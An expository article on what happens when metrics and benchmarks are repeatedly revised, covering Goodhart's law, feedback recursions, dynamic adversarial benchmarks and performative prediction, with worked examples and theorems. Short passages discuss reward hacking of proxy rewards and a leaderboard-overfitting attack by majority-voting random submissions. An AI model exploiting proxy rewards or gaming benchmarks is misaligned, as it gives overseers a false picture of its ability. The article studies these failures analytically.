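# Convergence, cycling and path dependence when benchmarks and metrics are repeatedly revised

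## What it means to revise a measure, and how revision can end

A measure is a number or rule that stands in for something harder to observe. Schools use exams to estimate learning, and AI developers use benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) to estimate ability. Once money or reputation depends on the number, people try to improve the number itself, and it becomes a worse guide to what it stood for. The measure's owner then revises it, for example by writing a new exam or refitting a credit model to fresh data. The people being measured adapt, and eventually the owner has to revise it again. Economists, game theorists and machine-learning researchers have all studied where such a sequence leads. It can reach the result the owner wanted, settle somewhere else, cycle, diverge without limit, or end in a place that depends on early accidents.

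The drift is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Goodhart (2006) restates the law as saying that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, an article by the anthropologist Strathern (1997) on the auditing of British universities. Goodhart later cited that wording himself, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out.

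How bad the failure gets depends on the errors in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount, with frequent large differences favouring the strong form. Their proof assumes that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that the result still holds when both the goal and the error rarely take extreme values.

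All of this concerns a single failure, and describing what happens afterwards requires three terms. The *goal* is what the owner of a measure wants. The *measure* is the score, benchmark, reward, rule or quota that stands in for the goal. A *revision round* is one change to the measure followed by one adaptation by whoever or whatever is being measured. In chatbot training, for instance, the goal is what *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the "true, unobserved objective", and the measure is a reward built from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checks. One round consists of collecting new ratings, refitting the reward and training the chatbot on it again.

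This can go wrong even when nobody cheats. When a navigation service recommends the fastest road, drivers take it and the road fills up. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* to argue that predictions that change their own target are a wider phenomenon than Goodhart's law.

If an optimizer is strong enough, trying to write a good enough measure at the start may be hopeless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A companion result shows that an imperfect reward can still improve on the present state of affairs if the agent's capability is limited enough. It therefore matters a good deal whether repeatedly revising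 a measure works.

### One recursion, five endings

The simplest model of repeated repair has one number in it. Take a video platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and gives prominent places to videos with high predictions, an example from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Suppose the quality of the video alone would earn one minute of viewing, and each predicted minute adds another *b* minutes through prominence. After every round the platform sets its prediction to what viewers actually did:

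next value = *a* + *b* × current value

Here *a* is the outcome without feedback, and *b*, the feedback coefficient, is how far the outcome moves when the prediction moves by one unit. In this example, *a* is 1, the first prediction is 0, and the goal is to learn what quality alone earns, which is also 1.

A negative *b* needs a different example, such as traffic. A side road would save a driver one minute if nobody recommended it, but each minute of predicted saving draws in enough cars to cancel some of the benefit. A negative saving means that the side road makes the trip longer.

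| *b* | First values | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | settles at 2/3 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | alternates for ever |
| −1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | swings ever wider |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | runs away |

A stable point is a value that the update leaves unchanged, so it solves *x* = *a* + *bx*, which gives *x* = *a*/(1 − *b*). Subtracting that value from both sides of the recursion shows that each round multiplies the difference between the current value and the stable point by *b*. The difference shrinks toward zero if *b* is strictly between −1 and 1, grows if *b* is below −1 or above 1, and keeps its size but changes sign if *b* = −1. If *b* = 1, there is no stable point, and the values in the table go 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The last three rows of the table have stable points at 0.5, 0.4 and −2,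 but a process that starts anywhere else never reaches its stable point.

The first two rows are the uncomfortable ones, I think most readers would agree, because nothing looks broken.

With *b* = 0.5, the platform ends up predicting two minutes and viewers watch for two minutes. Every check against fresh data therefore confirms the prediction, although quality accounts for only half of the watch time. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

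The platform could have found the right answer before reaching the resting point. From the values 0, 1, 1.5, it can calculate that the prediction moved by 1 and then by 0.5. The second move divided by the first is *b*, and *a* follows from that. Hardt proves that two updates are enough in this kind of model, even when the process is diverging. At the resting point, however, both moves are zero and the ratio is undefined, so an owner who waits for the process to settle loses the evidence needed to find *b*. The method also requires *a* and *b* to stay the same from one round to the next, which is a strong assumption when people are learning.

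### Four questions to keep apart

People who ask whether revision "converges" may be asking any of four questions: whether the process settles, whether it settles on the goal, whether the result depends on the starting point, and how many rounds it takes. Answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others, since a process can, for example, settle somewhere other than the goal.

Repeated revision can settle only if some value would need no further revision once adopted. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a published prediction can come true if the outcome lies in a bounded range and responds to the prediction without jumps. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a jump, in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Repeated refitting produces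 1, 0, 1, 0, much like the third row of the table, except that here no prediction would confirm itself.

Whether the value where revision settles is the right one depends on what the owner wanted. If the video platform only wanted accurate forecasts, 2 was a fine answer. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a coin whose bias shifts with the prediction. If both constants in their formula are 0.2, three predictions could count as correct: a lean of 0.2 away from even, which is the coin's bias without feedback; 0.25, where refitting settles; and about 0.33, which has the smallest average error because exaggerating the lean makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

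The starting point does not affect where the process ends up if the update is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion each round. With *b* = 0.5, processes that start at 0 and 10 are 10 apart, then 5, then 2.5, and both approach 2. With *b* = −1, the gap never closes, and a process that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 for ever. With *b* = 1.5, a tiny difference at the start can change the direction of the process, because a start just above −2 leads to unlimited growth and a start just below it leads to unlimited decline.

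Even when the starting value stops mattering, the values may never settle. If *b* stays at 0.5 but the environment changes so that *a* is 1 in one round and 3 in the next, the values end up alternating between 3⅓ and 4⅔, wherever they start.

A process with *b* = 0.5 that starts at 0 comes within 0.01 of its stable point in 8 rounds. With *b* = 0.9 it takes 66 rounds, and with *b* = 0.99 it takes 917. A platform that refits its model every night completes 66 rounds in about two months. A regulator that rewrites its rules once a decade would need 660 years, so convergence is of little use to it.

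### When the other side chooses too

The recursion treats people's response as fixed, with a coefficient, whereas game theory lets them choose. A *best response* is the action that serves a party best, given what the other party is currently doing. Suppose an examiner can set questions from chapter A or chapter B, a student has time to study only one, and the examiner wants to test the chapter the student hasn't studied. The examiner picks A, the student studies A, the examiner switches to B, the student follows, and after four moves they are back where they began. If instead both want the exam to match the studying, and both gain more from meeting on B, they can still get stuck on A. When they start there, neither gains by switching alone, so the process settles immediately on the worse option because of where it started.

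Both outcomes also occur beyond small examples. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) studies two players who take turns at best responses in games with randomly drawn payoffs. When one player's gain is the other's loss and each has *n* options, the expected number of resting points is (*n*!)²/(2*n* − 1)!. This is two thirds for two options each and about 1/9,000 for ten, so play tends to cycle. When the players share the same payoffs, play always settles, but with ten options each there are on average about five resting points, so where it settles tends to depend on where it starts.

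Real rule-makers and the people they judge have partly opposed interests, which random payoffs don't represent, so these figures indicate only tendencies. The order of moves also matters. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) found that in large games, play almost never reaches a resting point when players take turns in a fixed order, but almost always does when the order is random and a resting point exists. A player who plans ahead may also hold back now to keep later targets low, which economists call the ratchet effect.

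Best response uses only the latest move, whereas a *no-regret learner* uses the whole history. Regret is the gap between what the learner earned and what the best single fixed choice would have earned. Suppose a student who switched between chapters passed 50 of 100 exams, but would have passed 55 by always studying chapter A, the best single chapter. The student's regret is 5, or 0.05 per exam. A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time. Standard methods keep total regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so about 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, or 0.1 and 0.01 per round.

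Guarantees for such learners usually concern the *average iterate*, the average of all choices so far, and not the *last iterate*, the choice in force now. The third row of the table shows the difference. The values 0, 1, 0, 1 never settle, but their running average goes 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and closes in on 1/2, which is exactly the stable point. (Averaging is no cure in general: with *b* = −1.5 the average swings ever wider too.)

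The same split appears between opponents. If two no-regret learners play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, their average choices approach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that their actual choices may still cycle or become chaotic. For one standard method, the current choice even moves away from the equilibrium while the average approaches it, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). The last iterate is usually what matters to people subject to a measure, since a student, for example, sits one particular exam and not the average of all exams ever set.

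### What theorems, experiments and records can show

A theorem shows that the process settles if *b* lies between −1 and 1, but it does not give the value of *b* for any actual bank or benchmark. Measuring *b* would require deploying many different models and recording how people respond to each. This is expensive and sometimes unethical, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has done it. The mathematics of revision is therefore much better understood than which case applies to a particular measure.

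Experiments can help explain the mechanism because the experimenter can choose the goal and keep measuring progress towards it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to stand in for true human preference. They had it judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers, trained much smaller models on those judgements, and then optimized against the small models while scoring the results with the large one. The best attainable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to repair a measure with more data of the same kind. However, the "true" preference was itself a model, and people's preferences may be harder to capture.

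Historical records have the opposite strengths. Benchmark owners really have replaced their tests, and regulators have rewritten the rules for banks, over decades and with a great deal at stake. But hardly anyone observed the goal along the way. Scores on a revised test that climb and then level off could come from a process closing in on the goal, or from one like the first row of the table, which approaches 2.

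## Benchmarks that add the cases models get wrong

In a dynamic benchmark, annotators look for cases that current AI models get wrong, the benchmark's owner adds those cases, and developers fit new models to the enlarged set. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which tests whether one sentence follows from another, went through three such rounds, during which the models became more robust and the test questions harder. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) recommends periodic refreshes and adversarial data collection to keep benchmarks useful for longer.

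But a benchmark can stay hard without making models any better. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that it can happen that further improvement is no longer guaranteed after three rounds.

### Three rounds and a vote

Their model starts from a fixed population of cases, each with a right answer and a frequency. The goal is a classifier (here, a program that sorts cases into two classes) that makes few errors on this population. The benchmark is the measure, and at first it holds whatever data the owner managed to collect. Each round has three steps:

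1. Developers fit a classifier to the current benchmark, with an error rate there of at most ε.
2. Annotators find every case in the population that this classifier gets wrong.
3. The owner rebuilds the benchmark as an equal mixture of the original data and all the error sets found so far.

After the last round, the classifiers vote on each case, and the majority answer is the final one. An error rate of ε may not be low enough to justify stopping at once, because a classifier that is right on 95% of cases is not much use to people whose cases mostly fall in the other 5%.

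Suppose first that developers can fit any benchmark perfectly, so ε is zero. If the original data covered the whole population, they would finish in one round. Otherwise, the first classifier gets some of the missing cases wrong, and the annotators add them. The second classifier gets those cases right but makes new errors, and the third avoids the errors of both. No two of the three classifiers miss the same case, so their majority vote is always right.

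Every classifier with an error rate above 5% adds more than 5% of the population to the benchmark, so fewer than 20 such classifiers can ever appear. The vote is essential because the latest classifier could still be one of them.

Real developers leave some errors. Suppose the original data match the population and ε is 0.01. The first classifier then errs on at most 1% of cases. The second benchmark is half original data and half first-round errors, and an error rate of ε on the whole allows at most 2ε on either half. The second classifier therefore errs on at most 2ε of the population, and on at most 2ε of the cases that the first one missed. The third benchmark has three equal parts, which allows the third classifier up to 3ε on each. These limits give the share of cases that each pair can miss together:

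- first and second: ε × 2ε = 2ε²
- first and third: ε × 3ε = 3ε²
- second and third: 2ε × 3ε = 6ε²

The vote is wrong on at most the sum, 11ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 0.11% of cases, compared with a limit of 1% after a single round.

The bound gets worse if the original data differ from the population. Shirali and colleagues measure this difference by comparing how often two classifiers disagree on the original data with how often they disagree on the population. If *d* is the largest gap for any pair of available classifiers, the bound becomes 11ε² + 8ε*d*. With ε = 0.01 and *d* = 0.05, it rises from 0.11% to 0.51%, so most of the bound comes from this difference.

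### Why more rounds may add nothing

The limits of 2ε and 3ε keep growing as parts are added. In a benchmark with *n* equal parts, a classifier can get a fraction *n*ε of any one part wrong and still have an overall error rate of ε. With ε = 0.01 and a hundred parts, it can fail on an entire error set that annotators collected years before. Machine-learning researchers call this forgetting. It can happen even though the owner never deleted the old cases, because each batch now counts for only 1% of the score.

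Shirali and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the vote's error. However many rounds the owner runs, and however the owner weights the error sets and the votes, some populations and sequences of classifiers satisfy all the rules but leave the vote wrong on at least ε²/8 of cases.

Suppose, in their construction, that ε = 0.01 and there are 80,000 equally common cases. Every classifier gets one of these, the core case, wrong. Each classifier also misses 199 other cases that no other classifier misses in the first 200 rounds. The annotators report all 200 errors each time, so the core case appears in every error set but makes up only 1/200 of each. However many sets the owner mixes in, the core case never exceeds 0.5% of the benchmark, and developers may get 1% wrong. After 200 rounds, at least one old error set makes up no more than 0.5% of the benchmark, so developers can resubmit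 the classifier that produced it and still meet the 1% limit. Since every classifier they submit misses the core case, the vote always misses it too.

The result requires 1/ε to be a whole number and a family of classifiers flexible enough to label some set of 8/ε² cases (80,000 here) in every possible way. A companion theorem gets a similar bound from a very simple family, classifiers that pick out two intervals on a line, provided that the original data rank the cases by frequency in the same order as the population does. Both theorems show only that a bad sequence can occur. The upper and lower bounds are also far apart. In the example, three rounds guarantee at most 88 errors among the 80,000 cases, while the lower bound rules out any guarantee below one. "No provable benefit beyond three rounds" is true of the order of magnitude, ε², but the proofs leave open whether a fourth or a tenth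 round could lower the guaranteed maximum from 88 errors to 5.

To find out whether bad sequences are common, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, an older dataset for the same task as Adversarial NLI. They trained one small classifier on each dataset and kept only the examples it got right, so a classifier of the same design could in principle reach zero error. They then ran the process 100 times on the pictures and 50 times on the sentence pairs, starting each new classifier from different random settings. The computer identified every error, so no annotator could miss one. On both datasets, the vote's error levelled off above zero.

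In Shirali and colleagues' picture runs, the vote's error after four rounds barely predicted its error after 25 (a correlation of 0.18, reported in their appendix). They conclude that a good run stays good, based on the spread between runs, which stayed about the same from round to round. That doesn't quite follow, because runs could swap places without changing the spread. A better predictor of the final error was the extent to which the errors that early classifiers shared fell on cases the vote also missed, as they do in the constructed example. Its correlation with the final error was 0.46 for pictures after four rounds and 0.68 for sentences after six. So the core of shared errors seems to be part of what goes wrong in practice, though it explains only about a fifth of the variation for pictures and under half for sentences. The classifiers were also tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 adjustable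 parameters.

### Wrong labels crowd out the rest

Everything so far assumes that the benchmark labels every case correctly. Suppose instead that the labels for 5% of the population are effectively coin flips, because annotators disagree or the question is ambiguous. No classifier can match more than about half of those labels, so every error set contains about half of the coin-flip cases, or 2.5% of the population. If ε is 0.01, correctly labelled cases add at most another 1% of the population. Coin-flip cases therefore make up at least 71% of what the annotators collect. When the owner mixes this with the original data in equal parts, the share of coin-flip cases in the benchmark rises from 5% to at least 38% in a single round.

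Shirali and colleagues prove that the noisy cases keep a substantial share for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε, where δ is the noisy fraction of the population. The guaranteed share shrinks as the rounds go on. Meanwhile, developers spend effort on questions that have no answer, and their classifiers may get worse on ordinary questions.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* finds that benchmarks with adversarial or continuously updated data, such as those on the Dynabench platform, tend to resist saturation, the point at which the best models bunch together near the top. Resisting saturation is a common test of a benchmark's quality, but a benchmark full of items whose correct answers are effectively random would also pass it.

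The cases on which models and labels disagree can be noisy. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes an attempt to relabel ImageNet, an image dataset used in computer vision for over a decade, with trained in-house annotators and detailed guidelines. On a set of hard images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, the annotators admitted a mistake or incorporated the model's answer about half the time. A dynamic benchmark would have collected all of these images as model failures.

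Checking labels helps, but it requires extra labelling and means discarding many examples. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, paid crowd workers to write training sentences for 20 rounds and had at least three other workers label each one. They discarded 37% of the sentences written to fool a regularly updated model, compared with 30% of those written with no model to fool. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts. *Adversarial NLI* checked its development and test questions but not all of its training examples.

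Label noise matters much less in an ordinary test set. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that one noisy label per case is the best choice for benchmarking with unreliable annotators. That advice doesn't apply to a benchmark that selects for disagreement, because the selection concentrates the bad labels.

### Collecting the errors of the vote

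In the 80,000-case example, the owner collects each classifier's errors separately, so the core case is mixed in with 199 others. Collecting the errors of the classifiers' vote instead would isolate the core case. Shirali and colleagues build a two-level design on this idea. The owner runs three rounds, takes the vote, asks annotators for the vote's errors and mixes them with the original data. A second set of three rounds starts from this mixture, and a third set starts with the errors of both earlier votes. The final answer is a vote among the three votes. In the example, the core case would make up half of the benchmark at the start of the second set, so no classifier with a 1% error rate could miss it.

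If the original data match the population, the final vote errs on at most 543ε³ of cases. This is less than one might hope for, because if each level squared the error of the level below, two levels would give order ε⁴. Shirali and colleagues show that the two-level design can't guarantee better than ε³/2. The large constant matters as well:

| ε | Limit after three rounds (11ε²) | Limit with two levels (543ε³) |
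| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% | 54% |
| 5% | 2.75% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.054% |
| 0.1% | 0.0011% | 0.000054% |

The two-level guarantee is better only when ε is below about 2%. At ε = 5% it is weaker than the 5% developers started with, and at 10% even the three-round guarantee is worthless. These are worst-case limits, and real results could be much better, but a benchmark owner whose models still fail 5% of cases has no theoretical reason to add the second level.

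The design takes nine rounds of model building, which have to run one after another because separate teams of annotators working in parallel might find the same failures. A third level would take 27 rounds, while the longest study of a dynamic benchmark that Shirali and colleagues knew of had 20. The annotators' task also gets harder. With ε = 0.01, the first vote may fail on only one case in 900, and the design requires annotators to find all such cases.

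Another way past the floor is to let the model grow instead of the dataset. This is close to boosting, a standard technique where each new classifier concentrates on what the earlier ones got wrong and then joins them in a weighted sum. If every classifier misses a case, boosting keeps raising its weight until developers can no longer meet their error rate without getting it right, whereas in a dynamic benchmark its share of the dataset can stay below their tolerance indefinitely. The error of the combined model after *t* rounds is at most e^(−(1−2ε)²*t*/2), which shrinks to zero as *t* grows. With ε = 0.01, this bound matches the three-round vote after 15 rounds, and after 24 it is below one in 80,000, the error rate at which the dynamic benchmark can stick.

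The weights have to cover the whole population, including cases nobody has collected, and computing them requires a sum over every possible case. Shirali and colleagues also analyse a version that needs only the current model's errors and near-errors, which annotators could supply. But its guaranteed speed depends on the number of possible cases, which is so large for text or images that the guarantee is useless.

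### Annotators, developers and goals outside the model

No real team of annotators finds every error. Assuming that they do strengthens the negative results, since the process can stall even with perfect annotators, but it weakens the positive ones. A separate line of theory gives the learner only one counterexample for each wrong guess. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) studies counterexamples chosen at random. If the right answer is also drawn at random from a known distribution, the expected number of guesses is roughly proportional to the Littlestone dimension, a standard count of how many mistakes a learner can be forced to make. No such limit holds for every possible right answer. For example, when the candidates are sets that don't overlap and the right one covers only rare cases, most counterexamples rule out only the latest guess.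 *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) extends the analysis to other ways of choosing the counterexample, such as always giving the simplest one. Both papers relax the assumption that annotators find every error, but their learners get correct labels and can remember every counterexample, so neither paper covers the forgetting that causes the stall.

Wallace and colleagues tested the process with real annotators, who wrote 550 sentences per round about ten short passages. They wrote under three conditions, with no model to fool, with a fixed model, and with a model retrained after every round. For the first four rounds, the sentences written with no model produced the most accurate classifier. By round 20 the order had reversed. On about 1,000 questions that experts had written separately, the classifier trained on sentences written against the retrained model made 26% fewer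 errors than the one trained on sentences written with no model.

This is nearly the opposite of the theoretical result, in which gains stop after three rounds. The two are compatible because the theory assumes unlimited data in each round and concerns a vote among models, whereas Wallace and colleagues added a few hundred examples at a time and tested a single model. Their experiment is good evidence that a benchmark owner who adds data in small batches should not stop after three rounds. They stopped at round 20 because accuracy on their validation data had begun to level off. The best classifier then scored 84.4% on the experts' questions, compared with 93.2% for people. On two outside test sets, none of the three conditions gave a clear advantage.

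Owners can also remove or correct individual cases, which the model doesn't allow and the lower bound doesn't cover. The bound does cover an owner who drops a whole round's errors, since the weight of an error set can be zero. *MetaBench-Harness* (2026) revised a set of coding problems automatically for ten rounds and retired any scenario that had failed to get harder after two attempts in a row. Progress in the tasks' difficulty and in their power to separate models stalled in rounds 5 to 7 and then resumed, but Shirali and colleagues study a different measure, the error rate.

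In the theory, developers try only to fit the benchmark, and their scores are always accurate. Real test sets are finite, and developers can learn from the leaderboard. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves how large a fixed test set must be to keep the best scores accurate over *k* submissions by developers who react to earlier results. With a fixed number of scoring criteria, the size grows like the logarithm of *k*. If the number of criteria also grows like the logarithm of *k*, the size grows like the square root of *k*, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 requires ten times as many questions instead of twice as many. The paper also demonstrates an attack in which a developer submits random rules for sending each question to one of two language models, then combines the rules that the leaderboard reports by majority vote. In Shirali and colleagues' model,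 voting removes errors, but here it produces a high score that does not carry over to new questions.

Secrecy is the usual defence, but it may not be enough. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI developers who consider benchmark scores when dividing their budgets, and 51 groups of users who value a somewhat different mix of abilities. Keeping the test questions and their weighting private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to test, since they set users' needs and much else by hand. The simulation still shows how a gap can persist without cheating, because the benchmarks reward more reasoning and coding than users need.

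The proof that three rounds are enough depends most on the assumption that the population is fixed. The second classifier avoids the first one's errors because the owner still cares about the cases the first one got wrong. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* allows an adversary to change the right answer between rounds, but only to one that agrees with every counterexample already given, so earlier counterexamples remain valid. People who use a model aren't restricted in this way. If they stop asking what it answers badly, or ask harder questions once it handles the easy ones, the errors from round one may describe cases that no longer occur by round three, and the proof fails at its first step.

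## Retraining when people respond weakly to the model

The theory of dynamic benchmarks treats the population as fixed while the models change. Performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, also allows the deployed model to change the population. For example, if a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank trains its next model, the data include defaults that the previous model helped cause.

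The framework describes a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that fitting adjusts. The *distribution map* D assigns to each θ the data D(θ) that people generate once that model is in use. A loss function scores the model on each data point, and lower is better. A stable point is now a model θ with the lowest average loss of any model on its own data D(θ). A *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest average loss when each model is scored on its own data.

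Retraining is a way to search for a stable point. In each round the owner deploys a model, collects the data it produces, and replaces the model with whichever one has the lowest average loss on those data. This assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. That is a simplification, since borrowers, for example, who have learned how one model works may not forget it when the bank switches to another.

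### Why weak responses bring retraining to rest

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions, each with its own constant:

- *Strong convexity (γ).* As a function of the parameters, the loss is a bowl whose slope changes by at least γ for every unit of distance. It therefore has a single lowest point, and the sides near that point are not too flat.
- *Smoothness (β).* Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β.
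- *Lipschitz response (L).* Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most L. The distance here is the earth mover's distance, which is how far the data points must travel on average to turn one data set into the other by the cheapest route.

The response ratio is ρ = Lβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any start. After *t* rounds, the distance to that point is at most ρ^*t* times the starting distance.

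The proof tracks two models, A and B, that start a distance *d* apart, so their data sets are at most *Ld* apart. Refitting B to its own data puts the new B at the bottom of B's bowl, where the slope is zero. At that same spot, the slope of A's bowl is at most β*Ld*. A's bowl gains at least γ of slope for each unit of distance from its bottom, where the new A sits, so the new A and the new B are at most β*Ld*/γ = ρ*d* apart. One round of refitting therefore shrinks the gap from *d* to at most ρ*d*. Refitting doesn't move the stable point, so taking B to be that point gives the rate in the theorem.

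For the video platform that predicts watch time with one number and squared error, β and γ are both 2 and L is |*b*|, so ρ is also |*b*|. The theorem extends the condition |*b*| < 1 to models with many parameters.

At ρ = 0.5, seven rounds are enough to cut the distance a hundredfold. At ρ = 0.95 it can take 90.

A measure that is converging slowly can look as if it has already settled. The remaining distance can be up to ρ/(1 − ρ) times the latest change, which is equal to that change at ρ = 0.5 and 19 times as large at ρ = 0.95. At the higher value, an owner who stops once a revision moves the measure by less than one point could still be almost 19 points from the resting place.

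Retraining can succeed even when the ratio is above 1. Suppose promoting video A also sends viewers to video B, so that each minute predicted for A adds three minutes to B, and there is no other feedback. Here ρ is 3, yet A's prediction is right after one round and B's after two. Hardt gives the exact condition for linear responses, which depends on both the size of the influence and whether it loops back to where it started. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation with 18,357 real credit records, in which borrowers adjusted three of their ten recorded features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the response was weak and failed when it was strong. Only one of the strengths they tried met the theorem's condition, so the theorem didn't guarantee some of the successes.

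### What happens when a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of the three conditions can simply be dropped.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weakly people respond to the model. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is *y* = *L*θ with *L* > 0, and the loss is *y*θ. For a fixed *y*, the loss is linear in θ, so it is lowest at one end of the range. If θ is positive, *y* is positive, and retraining sets θ to −1. That makes *y* negative, so the next retraining sets θ to 1. The model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, even if *L* is a millionth.

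Retraining can also cycle when the loss has a kink and so is not smooth. Take the loss *C* × max(−1, *y*θ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², with *C* very large and *y* = 0.1θ. At θ = 2, the outcome is 0.2, and the large first term pushes θ down until *y*θ reaches −1, at θ = −5. The outcome is then −0.5, and the same term pushes θ back up to 2.

If the first two conditions hold but ρ is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge, as it does for the video platform with *b* = 1 or 1.5. The response can also jump, as it does when a doctor treats every patient above a cutoff, and then no value of L is large enough. This is one reason Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the restrictions on the response "patently false in practice".

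The owner can't do much about how people respond, but can change the loss. Adding (*c*/2)θ² to the loss in the straight-line example turns it into a parabola. The best reply to θ becomes −(*L*/*c*)θ, so repeated retraining shrinks θ toward zero if *c* is larger than *L*.

A penalty like this also speeds up retraining that already converges, but it changes the prediction that retraining settles on. Hardt shows that, for squared error, a penalty of δ times the squared prediction divides the feedback coefficient by 1 + δ. With *b* = 0.95 and δ = 0.95, each round multiplies the remaining distance to the settling point by 0.49 instead of 0.95, so seven rounds achieve what would otherwise take 90. The platform then settles on a prediction of 1 minute instead of 20, while viewers watch for 1.95 minutes. This is a poor forecast, although it exactly matches the viewing time that quality alone would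 produce. It matches only because δ equals *b*, and an owner who knew *b* could have calculated the answer directly.

### A stable model can be the worst one available

The optimum and the stable point can be as far apart as the range of models allows. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows this with a construction that can be restated as a platform choosing how heavily to promote a genre, from 0 to 1. The platform's profit is promotion × interest − promotion²/2, and the loss is minus the profit. Viewers' interest is 0.75 times the promotion they have been seeing. Here β and γ are both 1 and L is 0.75, so ρ is 0.75 and the theorem applies.

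For a given level of interest, the most profitable promotion is equal to the interest. The platform starts at full promotion, sees interest of 0.75, cuts promotion to 0.75, and interest falls again:

| Promotion | Profit once viewers respond | Profit the next refit promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.281 |
| 0.75 | 0.141 | 0.158 |
| 0.563 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
| 0.422 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

Judged by the current data, each refit looks like an improvement, but profit falls every round. The process converges to zero promotion, interest and profit, which is the worst outcome in the range. Full promotion would have earned 0.25 every round.

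Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways in which a new model can lower its loss. It can fit the current data better, which they call learning, or it can move the data somewhere more favourable, which they call steering. Retraining optimises only for learning. In the first round above, learning should lower the loss by 0.031, but the shift in viewers' interest then raises it by 0.141.

An owner who stops revising once revisions stop changing anything has tested only for stability. This test can't detect a better model whose advantage would appear only after people had responded to it. At zero promotion, for example, the platform's data show no interest in the genre, so refitting the model sets promotion to zero again. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that certifying an optimum means comparing it with every other model on the data that each of those models would produce, and the owner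 has never seen most of those data.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable point and any performative optimum is at most 2*L_z L*/γ, where *L_z* is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Suppose the points are *d* apart. On the stable point's data, the optimum's loss is at least (γ/2)*d*² higher than the stable point's, because of the loss function's curvature. Moving to the optimum's own data can lower its loss by at most *L_z Ld*. This reduction must at least offset the increase, because the optimum's loss on its own data can't exceed the stable point's loss on its own data. So (γ/2)*d*² is at most *L_z Ld*, which gives the bound.

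The bound is useful when L is small compared with γ/*L_z*. In the promotion example *L_z* is 1, so the bound is 1.5, which is larger than the whole range of choices, 1. Miller and colleagues show that in their construction the stable point is the worst model whenever ρ lies between ½ and 1, which is half of the range in which the theorem guarantees convergence. When ρ is below ½, the stable point in this construction is the optimum, but that isn't true in general. In the coin example ρ is only 0.2, yet refitting settles at a lean of 0.25 when the optimum is about 0.33.

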